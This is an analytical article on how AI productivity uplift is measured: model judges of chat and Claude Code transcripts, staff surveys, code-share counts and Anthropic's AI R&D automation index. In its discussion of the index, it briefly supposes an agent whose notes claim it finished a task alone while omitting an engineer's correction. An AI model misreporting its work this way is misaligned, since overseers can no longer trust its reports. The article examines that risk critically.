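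Agreement between prompts is even weaker evidence, because both prompts give the same model the same conversation and equally little information about the user. If Claude estimates four hours for a lesson plan that takes most teachers two, asking about an "employee" instead of a "professional" is unlikely to correct the error. The test shows that the ordering of tasks doesn't depend much on the wording. One wording could still produce estimates twice as high as the other, even with a correlation of 0.9.

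Random errors can also bias a total. If two tasks would each take an hour by hand, and the judge overestimates one by a factor of 2.5 and underestimates the other by the same factor, its estimates are 2.5 hours and 0.4 hours, a total of 2.9 hours instead of 2. Errors of two to three times could therefore inflate METR's daily totals even if the judge were as likely to be too low as too high. Anthropic's use of medians gives some protection against this.

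Anthropic concludes that the estimates are useful for comparing tasks and tracking changes. As with surveys, a constant error cancels in comparisons over time, but a developer that keeps upgrading its judge can't assume that the error stays constant. The size of the estimated saving is much less reliable. Suppose the estimate is 80%. If the task would have taken half as long without AI as the judge estimated, the true saving is 60%. If the user also spent twice as long as estimated, it is 20%. METR found errors of about that size in its judge. Earlier randomized trials, which Anthropic lists for comparison, mostly found savings between 14% and 56%.

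### The direction of the errors

People bring AI the tasks they expect it to do well. This doesn't bias an estimate of the time saved on those tasks, but the factor will be too high if applied to the rest of a person's work, or to people who tried the tool and gave it up. A later study of how success varies with task length (Anthropic, 2026) suggests how strong this selection might be. If the trend across all the chats continued to longer tasks, Claude would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 19 hours. The corresponding figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was two hours on METR's benchmark, where the researchers choose the tasks. Part of this gap comes from the user's help during a chat, and part from the different ways of judging success. But Anthropic also points out that its users decide which tasks to attempt, so the success rate partly measures their judgement about what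 will work.

Selection can also hide progress. If a better model leads people to bring harder versions of the same task, the success rate and the time savings factor may not change.

Work outside the recorded session also makes the factor too high, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's judge assesses sessions one at a time, which causes a related error. It can credit work that didn't last if a user starts again in a new session after a failed attempt or undoes the previous day's changes.

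A judge can count abandoned work as a success because users often don't say that something failed. Deng instructed her judge to treat a change of topic without complaint as a sign of success, and to give no credit if the agent failed and the user left. But the judge tended to count a task as a success whenever the user quit without explicitly objecting. Deng didn't separately test how well the judge distinguished successes from failures, although a few of the 34 transcripts contained failed tasks.

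The judge also seems to overestimate how long tasks would take without AI. Its estimate was longer than the human's in most of the 34 cases. It compares specialists with a generic engineer, and its estimates may also be inflated because agents break a job into small steps that a person would skip. Deng also asked several staff members at the end of the day how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. All their answers were below the judge's average factor for them. Since people tend to overrate AI's help, these lower answers are some evidence that the judge's figures are too high.

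Some errors make the estimates of time saved too low. METR counts a message that takes five seconds to type as a whole 10-minute window. Compression makes the judge underestimate the longest tasks, which could matter more as agents take on bigger projects. Anthropic also notes that the comparison with a professional leaves out the trouble of hiring one and explaining the job. That matters for a small business that would otherwise pay a lawyer, but hardly at all for a programmer fixing their own code. On balance, the errors that inflate the estimates look larger, particularly for METR's staff, who would have done most of the work themselves. Deng therefore seems right to call her factors an upper bound, and the same caution should apply to Anthropic's 80%.

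### Success and longer sessions

For its January 2026 report, Anthropic applied almost the same prompts for estimating time to a million chats from November 2025 and to a million records of requests that customers' software had sent to Claude. For the chats, the estimates averaged 3.1 hours without AI and 15.4 minutes with it, a speedup of about 12 times. The earlier average without AI was 1.4 hours. Users may have brought longer tasks, but much of the difference could come from how the times were averaged. The earlier figure used the median for each task, while the later one appears to be a plain average over conversations. If five conversations about the same task would take 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 12 hours by hand, their median is 1 hour and their mean is 3.

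Only 46% of these chats were for work, 19% were for coursework and 35% were personal, so it is often odd to compare the user with a professional. A student who gets help with an essay hasn't saved the hours a professional writer would have spent on it.

The main addition in January was a question asking Claude whether each task had succeeded. Claude judged that 67% of the chats and 49% of the software requests had. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of chats, and found that a simple question produced ratings closer to the human's than a more elaborate one did. It claims only that the measure is "directionally accurate".

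The success rate can be used in different ways. Anthropic multiplied the logarithm of each task's factor by the task's success rate, which considerably lowered its estimate of the effect on the economy. Applied to the averages, this reduces a factor of 12 to $12^{0.67}$, or about 5.3. One could instead assume that the user does the whole job by hand after every failure. The expected time is then 15.4 minutes plus 33% of 186 minutes, or about 77 minutes, and the factor is only 2.4. The right adjustment probably varies by task. A failed attempt at an essay may leave a usable outline, while a wrong calculation may be worthless, or even harmful if nobody notices the error.

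Anthropic (2026) repeated the measurements on chats from February and found that the average time without AI was about two minutes shorter. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or 3 points higher when Anthropic compared people doing the same kinds of task. They may have learned to use Claude better. But people who signed up, got poor results and left don't appear in the data, so long-term users would look more successful even if nobody had learned anything.

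For coding agents, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a stricter test. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. One model judge reads the whole session and rates whether the user succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. Another checks for hard evidence, such as saved code changes that match the request, passing tests, or the user's explicit confirmation of the result. A session counts as a *verified success* only if the first judge rates it a success and the second finds at least one such piece of evidence.

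Far fewer sessions pass the stricter test. Among users whom Claude rated as novices at the task, 77% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 15% were verified successes. For users with intermediate skill or better, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%. If a time savings estimate credited only verified successes, the factor for these more skilled users would be about a third as large as if it credited every partial success, assuming sessions of similar length. That would probably be too harsh, because someone who wanted code explained may get the explanation and leave without saving or confirming anything. The test also favours people who say when they are satisfied, which Anthropic offers as one reason managers had a slightly higher verified rate than software engineers.

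Even a verified success may not save time, because people may throw the code away, and Anthropic can't see whether they do. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, instead applied Deng's approach to 7,524 changes merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Merged changes are ones the project accepted, so they exclude most abandoned attempts. But they don't include a record of when the engineer was typing to an agent, so they are more useful for estimating how long the work would take by hand than how long it took with AI.

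The Claude Code study also moved away from hours as its measure of the work. Anthropic had a model estimate what each session's task would cost on a freelance marketplace, with the estimates calibrated against real job postings, and found that the average value rose by 27% over the seven months. Anthropic considers the estimates too coarse to read as dollar amounts. Their advantage is that they reflect what people would pay for a result, but they still describe the task and not what the user gained from having AI do it.

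In its June report, Anthropic (2026) says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more of the work happens in long sessions with agents. It now samples conversations continuously instead of for a week at a time, classifies what each one produced, and links usage to a survey of users. The shift to agents also makes time saved harder to estimate. The typical chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of messages, which give a judge some basis for estimating how long the user spent, but the typical Claude Code session that produces one has only a single message from the user. The transcript doesn't show whether the user then published the result unchanged or spent hours rewriting it.

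## Asking staff how much more productive they are

Asking staff how much more productive they are can cover their whole job, including work that transcripts may not show. Someone who publishes an article drafted by Claude knows how long they spent rewriting it and how much of their week they spend on meetings and reading. A survey also costs much less than an experiment. But respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI, and they may disagree about what "productive" means.

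### Anthropic's surveys

In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff reported an average productivity gain of 50%, up from 20% a year earlier. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes this as a two- to threefold increase, which is true of the reported gain but not of productivity itself.

Anthropic also runs smaller surveys when it releases a new model. Its system card for Claude 4, in May 2025, already had a section on an internal survey. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 16 people put their gains at between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. As factors, these gains range from 1.3 to 8, with a mean of 2.52 and a median of 2. One answer can change the mean a lot in a group this small. If only one person answered 700%, the mean of the other 15 was about 115%, or a factor of 2.15.

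The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later. Anthropic asked technical staff to compare their productivity with AI to what it would be without any. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

| Model | Respondents | Reported result | As a factor |
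|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 132 | 50% gain | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Mean gain of 152%, median of 100% | 2.52 (mean), 2 (median) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 | Geometric mean of about 4 times | 4 |

Both the model and the respondents change from row to row. METR found in its own survey that people who use AI more report larger gains, so a different mix of respondents could explain part of the rise. The answers still kept going up later in 2026, when staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model gave METR an average of about 12.

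The earlier surveys of similar engineers and researchers that METR lists all come from Anthropic or METR itself. Anthropic has also surveyed its customers, whose mean rating of 5.1 corresponds to "substantially more productive". Such a rating can't be converted into a productivity multiplier, and 42% of respondents gave no clear indication of how their productivity had changed. Anthropic adds that active users who agree to take a survey may be more likely than the average user to report benefits.

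### How the average changes the result

Answers about productivity are usually skewed because a few people give very high ones. In a made-up example, eight employees answer 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 16.

| Average | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle of the ordered answers | 2 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the answers and take the eighth root | 2.6 |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the answers and divide by eight | 4 |

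A company could truthfully report any of these as its average. If the person who answered 16 reconsiders and answers 8, the arithmetic mean drops to 3 and the geometric mean to 2.4, while the median stays at 2.

The right average depends on its purpose. If the eight people produced equal amounts without AI and their answers are accurate, the group now produces four times as much, which is the arithmetic mean. But half of that output comes from one person, so the result depends heavily on the accuracy of that person's answer.

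METR says people's errors may be multiplicative, which would be a reason to use the geometric mean. Suppose three people are all twice as productive with AI, but one answers half the true factor and another answers double, so their answers are 1, 2 and 4. The geometric mean is 2, which is correct, while the arithmetic mean is 2.33. The geometric mean doesn't correct an error that everyone shares. If all three answer double the true factor, the geometric mean is 4.

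The choice of average also affects comparisons between Anthropic's surveys. The 4 for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean, while the 2.52 for Opus 4.6 is an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same answers, so a like-for-like comparison would show a larger increase than the 59% found by dividing 4 by 2.52. If the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 was close to the median of 2, the typical answer doubled. If the answers for Mythos Preview followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of them between 2 and 8, their arithmetic mean would be about 5, which is also about twice the figure for Opus 4.6.

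### What "four times" could mean

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, worked out what the fourfold claim would mean if read literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without burning out. He calls this speedup a *serial labor acceleration* of 4.

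Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that AI was this useful to Anthropic. His own low-confidence guess is 1.55 for all work and about 1.75 for research engineering. He also thinks that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he believed the literal claim, his median forecast for AI that automates coding would shorten from four years to about 1.3. Nearly all of that change would come from concluding that the models were already more capable than he had realized.

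Anthropic's own account of the result suggests it meant something weaker. Anthropic cautions that uplift "on individual tasks" doesn't translate one-for-one into faster research, and estimates that doubling the pace of progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or a factor of about 40. Greenblatt thinks speeding up serial labor by a factor of about 5 would be enough. Either Anthropic has a very different model of AI progress from his, or its staff were answering a different question.

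METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which can give a much higher number. In one of METR's examples, an academic spends 4 hours of the working week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI speeds up nothing else, and the 4 hours are 10% of the week, the speedup is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9.$$

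This academic could honestly report being about four times as fast, even if the website is of little use to the project. Under Greenblatt's definition, the answer would be barely above 1.

Greenblatt also distinguishes between speeding up the staff and multiplying their number. Four times as many people are much less useful than the same people working four times as fast, presumably because some work must be done in sequence and larger groups need more coordination. He distinguishes both from the fraction of work done by AI, which could reach 90% without being nearly as useful as a tenfold speedup.

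A commenter on the Redwood Research post pointed out that Greenblatt's definition isn't ideal either. Staff who worked much faster without AI still wouldn't write as much code as staff with AI do, because coding would still be slow compared with their other work, so they would spend the extra time on something else. Someone answering Greenblatt's question therefore has to compare the value of two different sets of work, which is harder than estimating how long a task would take.

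Another reader suggested that people first judge a new model by the tasks that used to take up their time. Suppose an engineer codes for 30 hours a week and does other work for 10, and a new model makes coding ten times as fast. The same work now takes 13 hours, so the overall speedup is about 3. An engineer who still thinks of the job as mostly coding might answer 10. If this bias matters, people's answers about the same model should fall after a few months, as they notice how much time the other work takes. Other readers argued that a company can speed up much less than its employees do if some part of the process stays slow. Greenblatt agreed, but doubted that this was the main reason for the gap between 4 and his own estimate.

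Greenblatt's 1.55 is also hard to check. When a reader asked what evidence he would accept, he mentioned conversations with Anthropic employees and his own use of the model. Outsiders can't examine those conversations or the poll. His estimate has some support from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said on a podcast in February 2026 that coding models gave perhaps a 15–20% "total factor speed up". In the same month, Anthropic published a mean gain of 152% for Opus 4.6. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since Amodei was probably talking about the company's progress as a whole, but they show that estimates depend heavily on the question asked.

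### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, using more precise questions. The group included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. One question asked about speed. Three others asked about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". In paraphrase, they were:

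- How many months would it have taken you without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team had to replace you with copies of you who had no AI, how many would it need to hire?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected answers about speed to be higher because of task substitution, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. It had also expected higher answers to the question about copies than to the one about months, since splitting work between people is inefficient, but found no clear difference. Greenblatt's distinction between faster staff and more staff may be too fine for most respondents to apply in a questionnaire.

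The value medians are 47% to 67% of the speed median. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed, and the same ratio held for them, their fourfold answer would correspond to a value uplift of 1.9 to 2.7. The conversion is rough because the two groups have different jobs and Anthropic's staff were using a more capable model than most of METR's respondents could have had. Still, it suggests that staff reporting speed instead of value could explain much of the gap between 4 and 1.55, though not all of it.

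METR checked whether each person's answers were consistent. It gave respondents points for suspicious answers, such as reporting activities that added up to at least 150% of their working time, and removed the 10 people out of 359 who had more than five points. Only about a third of respondents had no suspicious answers. Among the 349 people left after the removal, answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated.

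Consistent answers can still be wrong. METR notes that the median value uplift of 1.3 recalled for March 2025 is broadly in line with what developers in its early 2025 trial believed about their own speed, although they were actually slower with AI. People may therefore be accurately remembering beliefs that were wrong at the time.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was worth 29% of their salary. This suggests they think AI helps them a great deal, but METR considers the evidence weak. METR used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate salaries from people's employers and locations, and some people offered more than their estimated wage. Employees also have little reason to pay for benefits that mostly go to their employer.

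### Checking the highest claims

METR looked more closely at the seven people who answered at least 10 to two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both were overstating the increase in value. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions of what agents had done didn't match its own sense of what agents can do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as greater speed or quantity than as greater value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

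None of the seven claims was clearly correct, which is a reason to distrust very high answers. This is weaker evidence about the median answer, because METR picked the answers most likely to be exaggerated. The reviewers also relied partly on their own impressions of what AI can do, and valuable work inside a company may leave no public trace.

Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, staff made several specific claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic acknowledges that it looked mainly at positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

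METR's own staff gave low answers, and METR leans towards thinking that knowing about its earlier trial made their estimates more accurate, though it also considers that they may have corrected too far. Their work may also differ from other respondents' work, or offer fewer opportunities to switch to the tasks that AI speeds up most. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. If knowing about the trial made the estimates more accurate, telling respondents about it before they answer would be an easy way to improve a survey, but if it made staff correct too far, doing so would bias the answers in the other direction.

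METR's medians are not a reliable guide to technical workers in general. METR found most of its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It suspects that those who finished the survey had thought unusually hard about AI or had unusual views on it. Around 70% were paid, with an average payment of $200, which probably brought in some people with no strong opinion. Half of respondents regularly used Claude Code.

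### Better questions and better-placed respondents

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed and make sure enough people answer. It also suggests surveying managers, or researchers who study productivity, rather than the people doing the work. Managers are more involved in deciding whether AI tools are worth their cost, and may be less influenced by how fast the work felt when they judge output. But they see little of how the work gets done, and may know no better than the employee how it would have gone without AI.

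Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand exactly what each definition of uplift means, even if they aren't a representative sample. This should reduce confusion about the question, but a small group of people interested in forecasting AI may share the same assumptions. A company could survey both these employees and a representative sample, and publish the results separately. Greenblatt also wants Anthropic to publish the survey's wording and how long people spent answering, to give its leaders' views, and to say so if it doesn't think the survey is very meaningful. Ideally, he would have a third party run the surveys the same way at several companies.

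Anthropic has since released more about the Mythos Preview poll in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt welcomed the added detail. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the card also contains an extended survey about what Mythos Preview could do. Respondents gave it an almost even chance of handling ambiguous week-long tasks.

Talking to respondents could be as useful as changing the questions. In a separate survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview's strengths and weaknesses, Anthropic asked whether the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One person thought it could. Anthropic suspected that clarifying the question in conversation would have lowered the numbers, as it had for the previous model, but it didn't hold those conversations this time. A company that held them for the productivity question could report the answers from before and after,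 which would show how many people had understood the question at first.

METR hopes to survey the same people again. The median respondent expected a value uplift of 2.5 by March 2027, and METR could compare this with what respondents report then. A mismatch would show that people are poor at predicting their own answers, but even matching answers could both be wrong. METR would also like to take away some respondents' access to AI tools for a month. Respondents would then have more reason to think about the question on giving up these tools, because they might have to live with their answer.

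## Counting output and rating how much work AI does

A company can count finished work without asking anyone to imagine how a month would have gone without AI. Its repositories show how much code its engineers merged, how much of that code AI wrote, and how much they merged two years ago. The company can also list the tasks its researchers do and rate how much of each one AI does. Neither method measures uplift directly, because counts leave out the value of the output and ratings leave out how much time AI saved.

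### Who wrote the code

Alphabet said in 2026 that AI generates half of new code at Google. Anthropic could attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude as of May 2026, up from low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

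Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the total includes lines that other software generated automatically. Suppose the system attributes 80 of 100 merged lines to Claude. Of the other 20, people wrote 12, Claude wrote 5, and other software generated 3. Claude and people together wrote 97 lines, and Claude wrote 85 of them, or about 88%.

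A line count also doesn't measure who did the thinking. If an engineer spends a day working out how to change a program and then describes the change to Claude in one paragraph, every line Claude writes still counts as Claude's work.

Anthropic measures output per engineer as merged lines of code divided by the number of engineers and days. It reports an eightfold increase but gives the baseline once as 2024 and once as 2021–2025. Output was already rising in 2025, so the increase can't be eightfold against both. The difference is probably small. If output in 2025 averaged 1.75 times the 2021–2024 level, the five-year average would be 1.15 times that level, and an eightfold increase on 2024 would be about a sevenfold increase on 2021–2025.

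Claude's share of merged code can be checked against the increase in merged code. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024. That would mean engineers write more code by hand than they did before coding agents existed, which is hard to believe because one Anthropic employee reports not having written any code for about five months. The code not written by Claude falls below the 2024 total only if Claude's share is above 87.5%. Claude's true share is therefore probably well above 80%, or automatically generated code has grown a lot.

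### Why a share is not an uplift

When AI writes 80% of the code, useful output can rise a lot or not at all. In a hypothetical example, a team used to write 100 lines a day, each with a value of 1.

| How the team uses AI | Lines by hand | Lines by AI | Value of each AI line | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces typing, and reviewing takes up the time saved | 20 | 80 | 1 | 100 |
| AI adds equally useful code | 100 | 400 | 1 | 500 |
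| AI adds code of little use | 100 | 400 | 0.05 | 120 |

Anyone who reads an 80% share as a fivefold gain is assuming that the team adds equally useful code. In general, if AI writes a share $a$ of the code, people write as much by hand as before, and all lines are equally valuable, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-a}.$$

This gives a factor of 10 for a share of 90%. Redwood Research thinks the true gain at that share is probably less than a factor of 2, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. Counting only merged code should exclude some of this code, since somebody had to think the change was worth proposing. But code that passes review can still have little value, such as a dashboard that nobody opens.

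The quality of the code also changes over time. Many Anthropic employees believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by the middle of 2026, though not all agree. A line count weights code from both periods equally.

Uplift can also be larger than the increase in code. A researcher who uses the time Claude saves to think of a better experiment may merge no extra lines.

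The value of AI's work is easier to estimate when somebody has measured the result. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the service through which customers' software uses its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic offers this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the four years are a new-task estimate and could greatly exceed what the fixes were worth. The fall in errors is better evidence, but how much it mattered depends on how common the errors were. Customers would have noticed the improvement if one request in a hundred had been failing, but hardly any would have noticed if it had been one in ten million.

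By mid-2026, activity across the software industry had risen even faster than Anthropic's output per engineer. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. Programmers are very unlikely to have become 14 times as productive in that time. Some of the growth could come from new users, and some from agents that save their work after every small step.

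Lines of code may also be getting worse as a measure of productivity at Anthropic. Its share filing reports a 45-fold increase in code, at least 5.6 times the eightfold increase it reported for the second quarter of 2026. The average productivity that staff reported only tripled between March and METR's later assessment. The two staff estimates came from different groups, but code seems to have grown much faster than even staff estimates of their productivity.

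### From pull requests to downloads

Increases tend to shrink as the measure gets closer to something a user would notice. He and colleagues (2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests in a study of 802 developers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

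Coding activity rose by up to 180% and releases by 30%, which are factors of 2.8 and 1.3. If both increases apply to the same developers, coding activity per release is now about 2.2 times what it was. The typical ratio may be lower, because 180% is the top of the range.

Some of the extra code may be waiting for people to review it or decide what to do with it. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code, and that staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The extra code may also improve each release without making releases more frequent, or it may be padding. Some of it may not have reached users yet, since a large program can take months to finish.

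The size of a pull request is particularly easy to change. If developers start splitting each change into two because agents make this easy, the count doubles with no increase in work. A simple comparison between AI users and non-users could also overstate the effect of AI, because early adopters may already have been more active than other developers.

Downloads are closer to what users value, but they depend on how much new software people want. If releases rise by 30% and total downloads stay the same, the average release gets 23% fewer downloads. The extra releases may be worse than the old ones, or the same number of users may be choosing from a wider range and finding programs that suit them better, a benefit that download counts wouldn't measure.

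The weak effect on downloads is a good reason not to treat coding activity as a measure of value, but it is limited evidence about AI companies. Most code a training team writes has no downloads because only colleagues use it. The closest equivalent to downloads might be the number of experiments that changed how the company trained its next model.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The index is meant to track AI's role in developing AI rather than ordinary workplace automation, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

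The index rates tasks from 0 to 5, using a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Anthropic calls the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | AI's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
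| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

A Chinese technology news site gives the most detailed account of how Anthropic built the index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company began with its own work records:

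1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, of which 378 were at the finest level. That is an average of about 40 sampled tasks for each of the finest categories.
3. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI was involved.
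4. A separate Claude judge gave each an automation level.

To turn the ratings into a share of all AI research and development, somebody also has to decide how much each category counts.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3. To reach AL5, Claude would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement. Anthropic's description of AL5 is slightly stricter than Epoch AI's, which allows a little human involvement. A task that Claude finishes alone after a person glances at the plan could therefore be at AL5 on Epoch AI's scale but at AL4 in Anthropic's index.

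The sample can only include work that a person or an agent recorded. Agents leave detailed records, while a researcher may spend an afternoon thinking about next month's experiments and write nothing. If the sample counts each recorded task equally, an agent that splits a job into 20 small tickets could get 20 times the weight of a person who does a similar job under one ticket. Both problems would make AI's share of the work look too large.

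The rise since February also depends on how Anthropic treated changes in the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company's chart starts in August 2025, almost a year before July 2026, when the tasks were collected. If Anthropic rated the July tasks for every earlier month, the index includes work that staff took on because AI had made it easier and leaves out work they had stopped doing. If it instead used different tasks for each month, the index could rise because staff moved towards tasks that Claude can lead, even if Claude's role in each task stayed the same. Rating one list of tasks from before the agents improved and another from July would help separate these effects.

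Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today. Using separate copies of Claude for the investigation and the rating gives less protection than using separate people. If an agent writes in its notes that it finished a task alone and leaves out an engineer's correction, both copies could accept the notes. METR's judge made a similar error with coding transcripts when users left without complaining. Staff could check the index by rating a random sample of the categories themselves, although they might overlook or exaggerate their own small interventions.

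Anthropic plans to publish these measures regularly and expects them to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down. A later change in the index might therefore reflect company policy as well as what Claude can do. In November, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat.

### How weights and cut-offs move the headline

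In this invented example, a research team has four categories of work.

| Category | Recorded tasks | Staff hours now | Hours without AI | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 40 | 20 | 100 | AL4 |
| Fixing failed runs | 30 | 20 | 40 | AL3 |
| Interpreting results | 20 | 30 | 30 | AL3 |
| Choosing experiments | 10 | 30 | 30 | AL2 |

AI leads only the writing of experiment code, but the share of work it leads depends on what the team counts. The last column below shows how that share changes if the judge decides that AI also leads the fixing of failed runs.

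| Weight | Share at AL4 | Share at AL3 or above | Share at AL4 if the judge raises one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each category equally | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Recorded tasks | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Staff hours now | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| Hours without AI | 50% | 85% | 70% |

The team could accurately report that AI leads 20% of its work or 50% of it, depending on how tasks are weighted. Weighting by current staff hours makes the most automated tasks count for less, because people no longer spend much time on them. Weighting by the hours each task would take without AI makes them count for more, but it relies on the same estimates of unaided time as the transcript studies, so it has the same errors.

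A cut-off can make a small change look large. Suppose a judge rates a task AL4 once AI does at least 70% of the steps, and a team has ten tasks in which AI does 60%, 61% and so on up to 69%. The team's share at AL4 is zero. If AI then does 5 percentage points more of every task, five tasks reach AL4 and the share becomes 50%. Anthropic's 26% could have come from many tasks moving slightly past the boundary, or from a very large change in the tasks that crossed it and a smaller change in the rest of the work. Publishing how close the judge thought each category was to the next level would help distinguish these cases.

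Converting automation levels to uplift requires another assumption, about how much time people save at each level. Suppose Anthropic's percentages are shares of the hours that the work would take without AI, with 26% at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% below. Suppose also that AL4 work takes a tenth of the original staff time and work below AL3 takes as long as before. If AL3 work is 1.25 times as fast as without AI, the time savings factor for all the work is

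$$\frac{1}{0.26 \times 0.1 + 0.64/1.25 + 0.10} \approx 1.6.$$

If AL3 work is three times as fast, the uplift factor is 2.9. The headline figure is 26% in both cases, so the uplift depends heavily on the speedup in the 64% of work that gets less attention.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the effect of the rise since February. If the 26% had previously been at AL3, and nothing else changed, the factor would have risen from 1.2 to 1.6 in the slower case and from 2.5 to 2.9 in the faster one. These increases are much smaller than a rise from almost nothing to a quarter of all work might suggest. Whether saving staff time speeds up AI progress is a separate question, which METR examined in its November assessment of Anthropic.

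### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has announced a capability milestone instead of the share of work AI does. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said its own measurements showed it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

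A company could reach this milestone while AI leads very little of its work, for instance if staff found the system too expensive or didn't trust it. Another company's AI could lead a large share of the work, all of it in small tasks, but be unable to handle a project that takes days. So neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's 26% shows which company has automated more.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. This is compatible with AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person may still correct the AI's course. If the person had to make most of the decisions, the task would be at AL3. Counting interventions does not distinguish a one-sentence hint from an hour of repairs.

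The figure also covers only successful tasks. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60, 33 of them with help. People intervened in 55% of the successes, but the agents completed only 27% of all the tasks alone.

Anthropic's success rate for Claude Code doesn't count sessions that needed corrections as successes, so the 33 tasks done with help would probably count as failures. By that measure, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Comparing this with OpenAI's figure would be misleading even if both companies had used the same definition, because their staff choose which tasks to give to agents. Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move its success rate in the short term.

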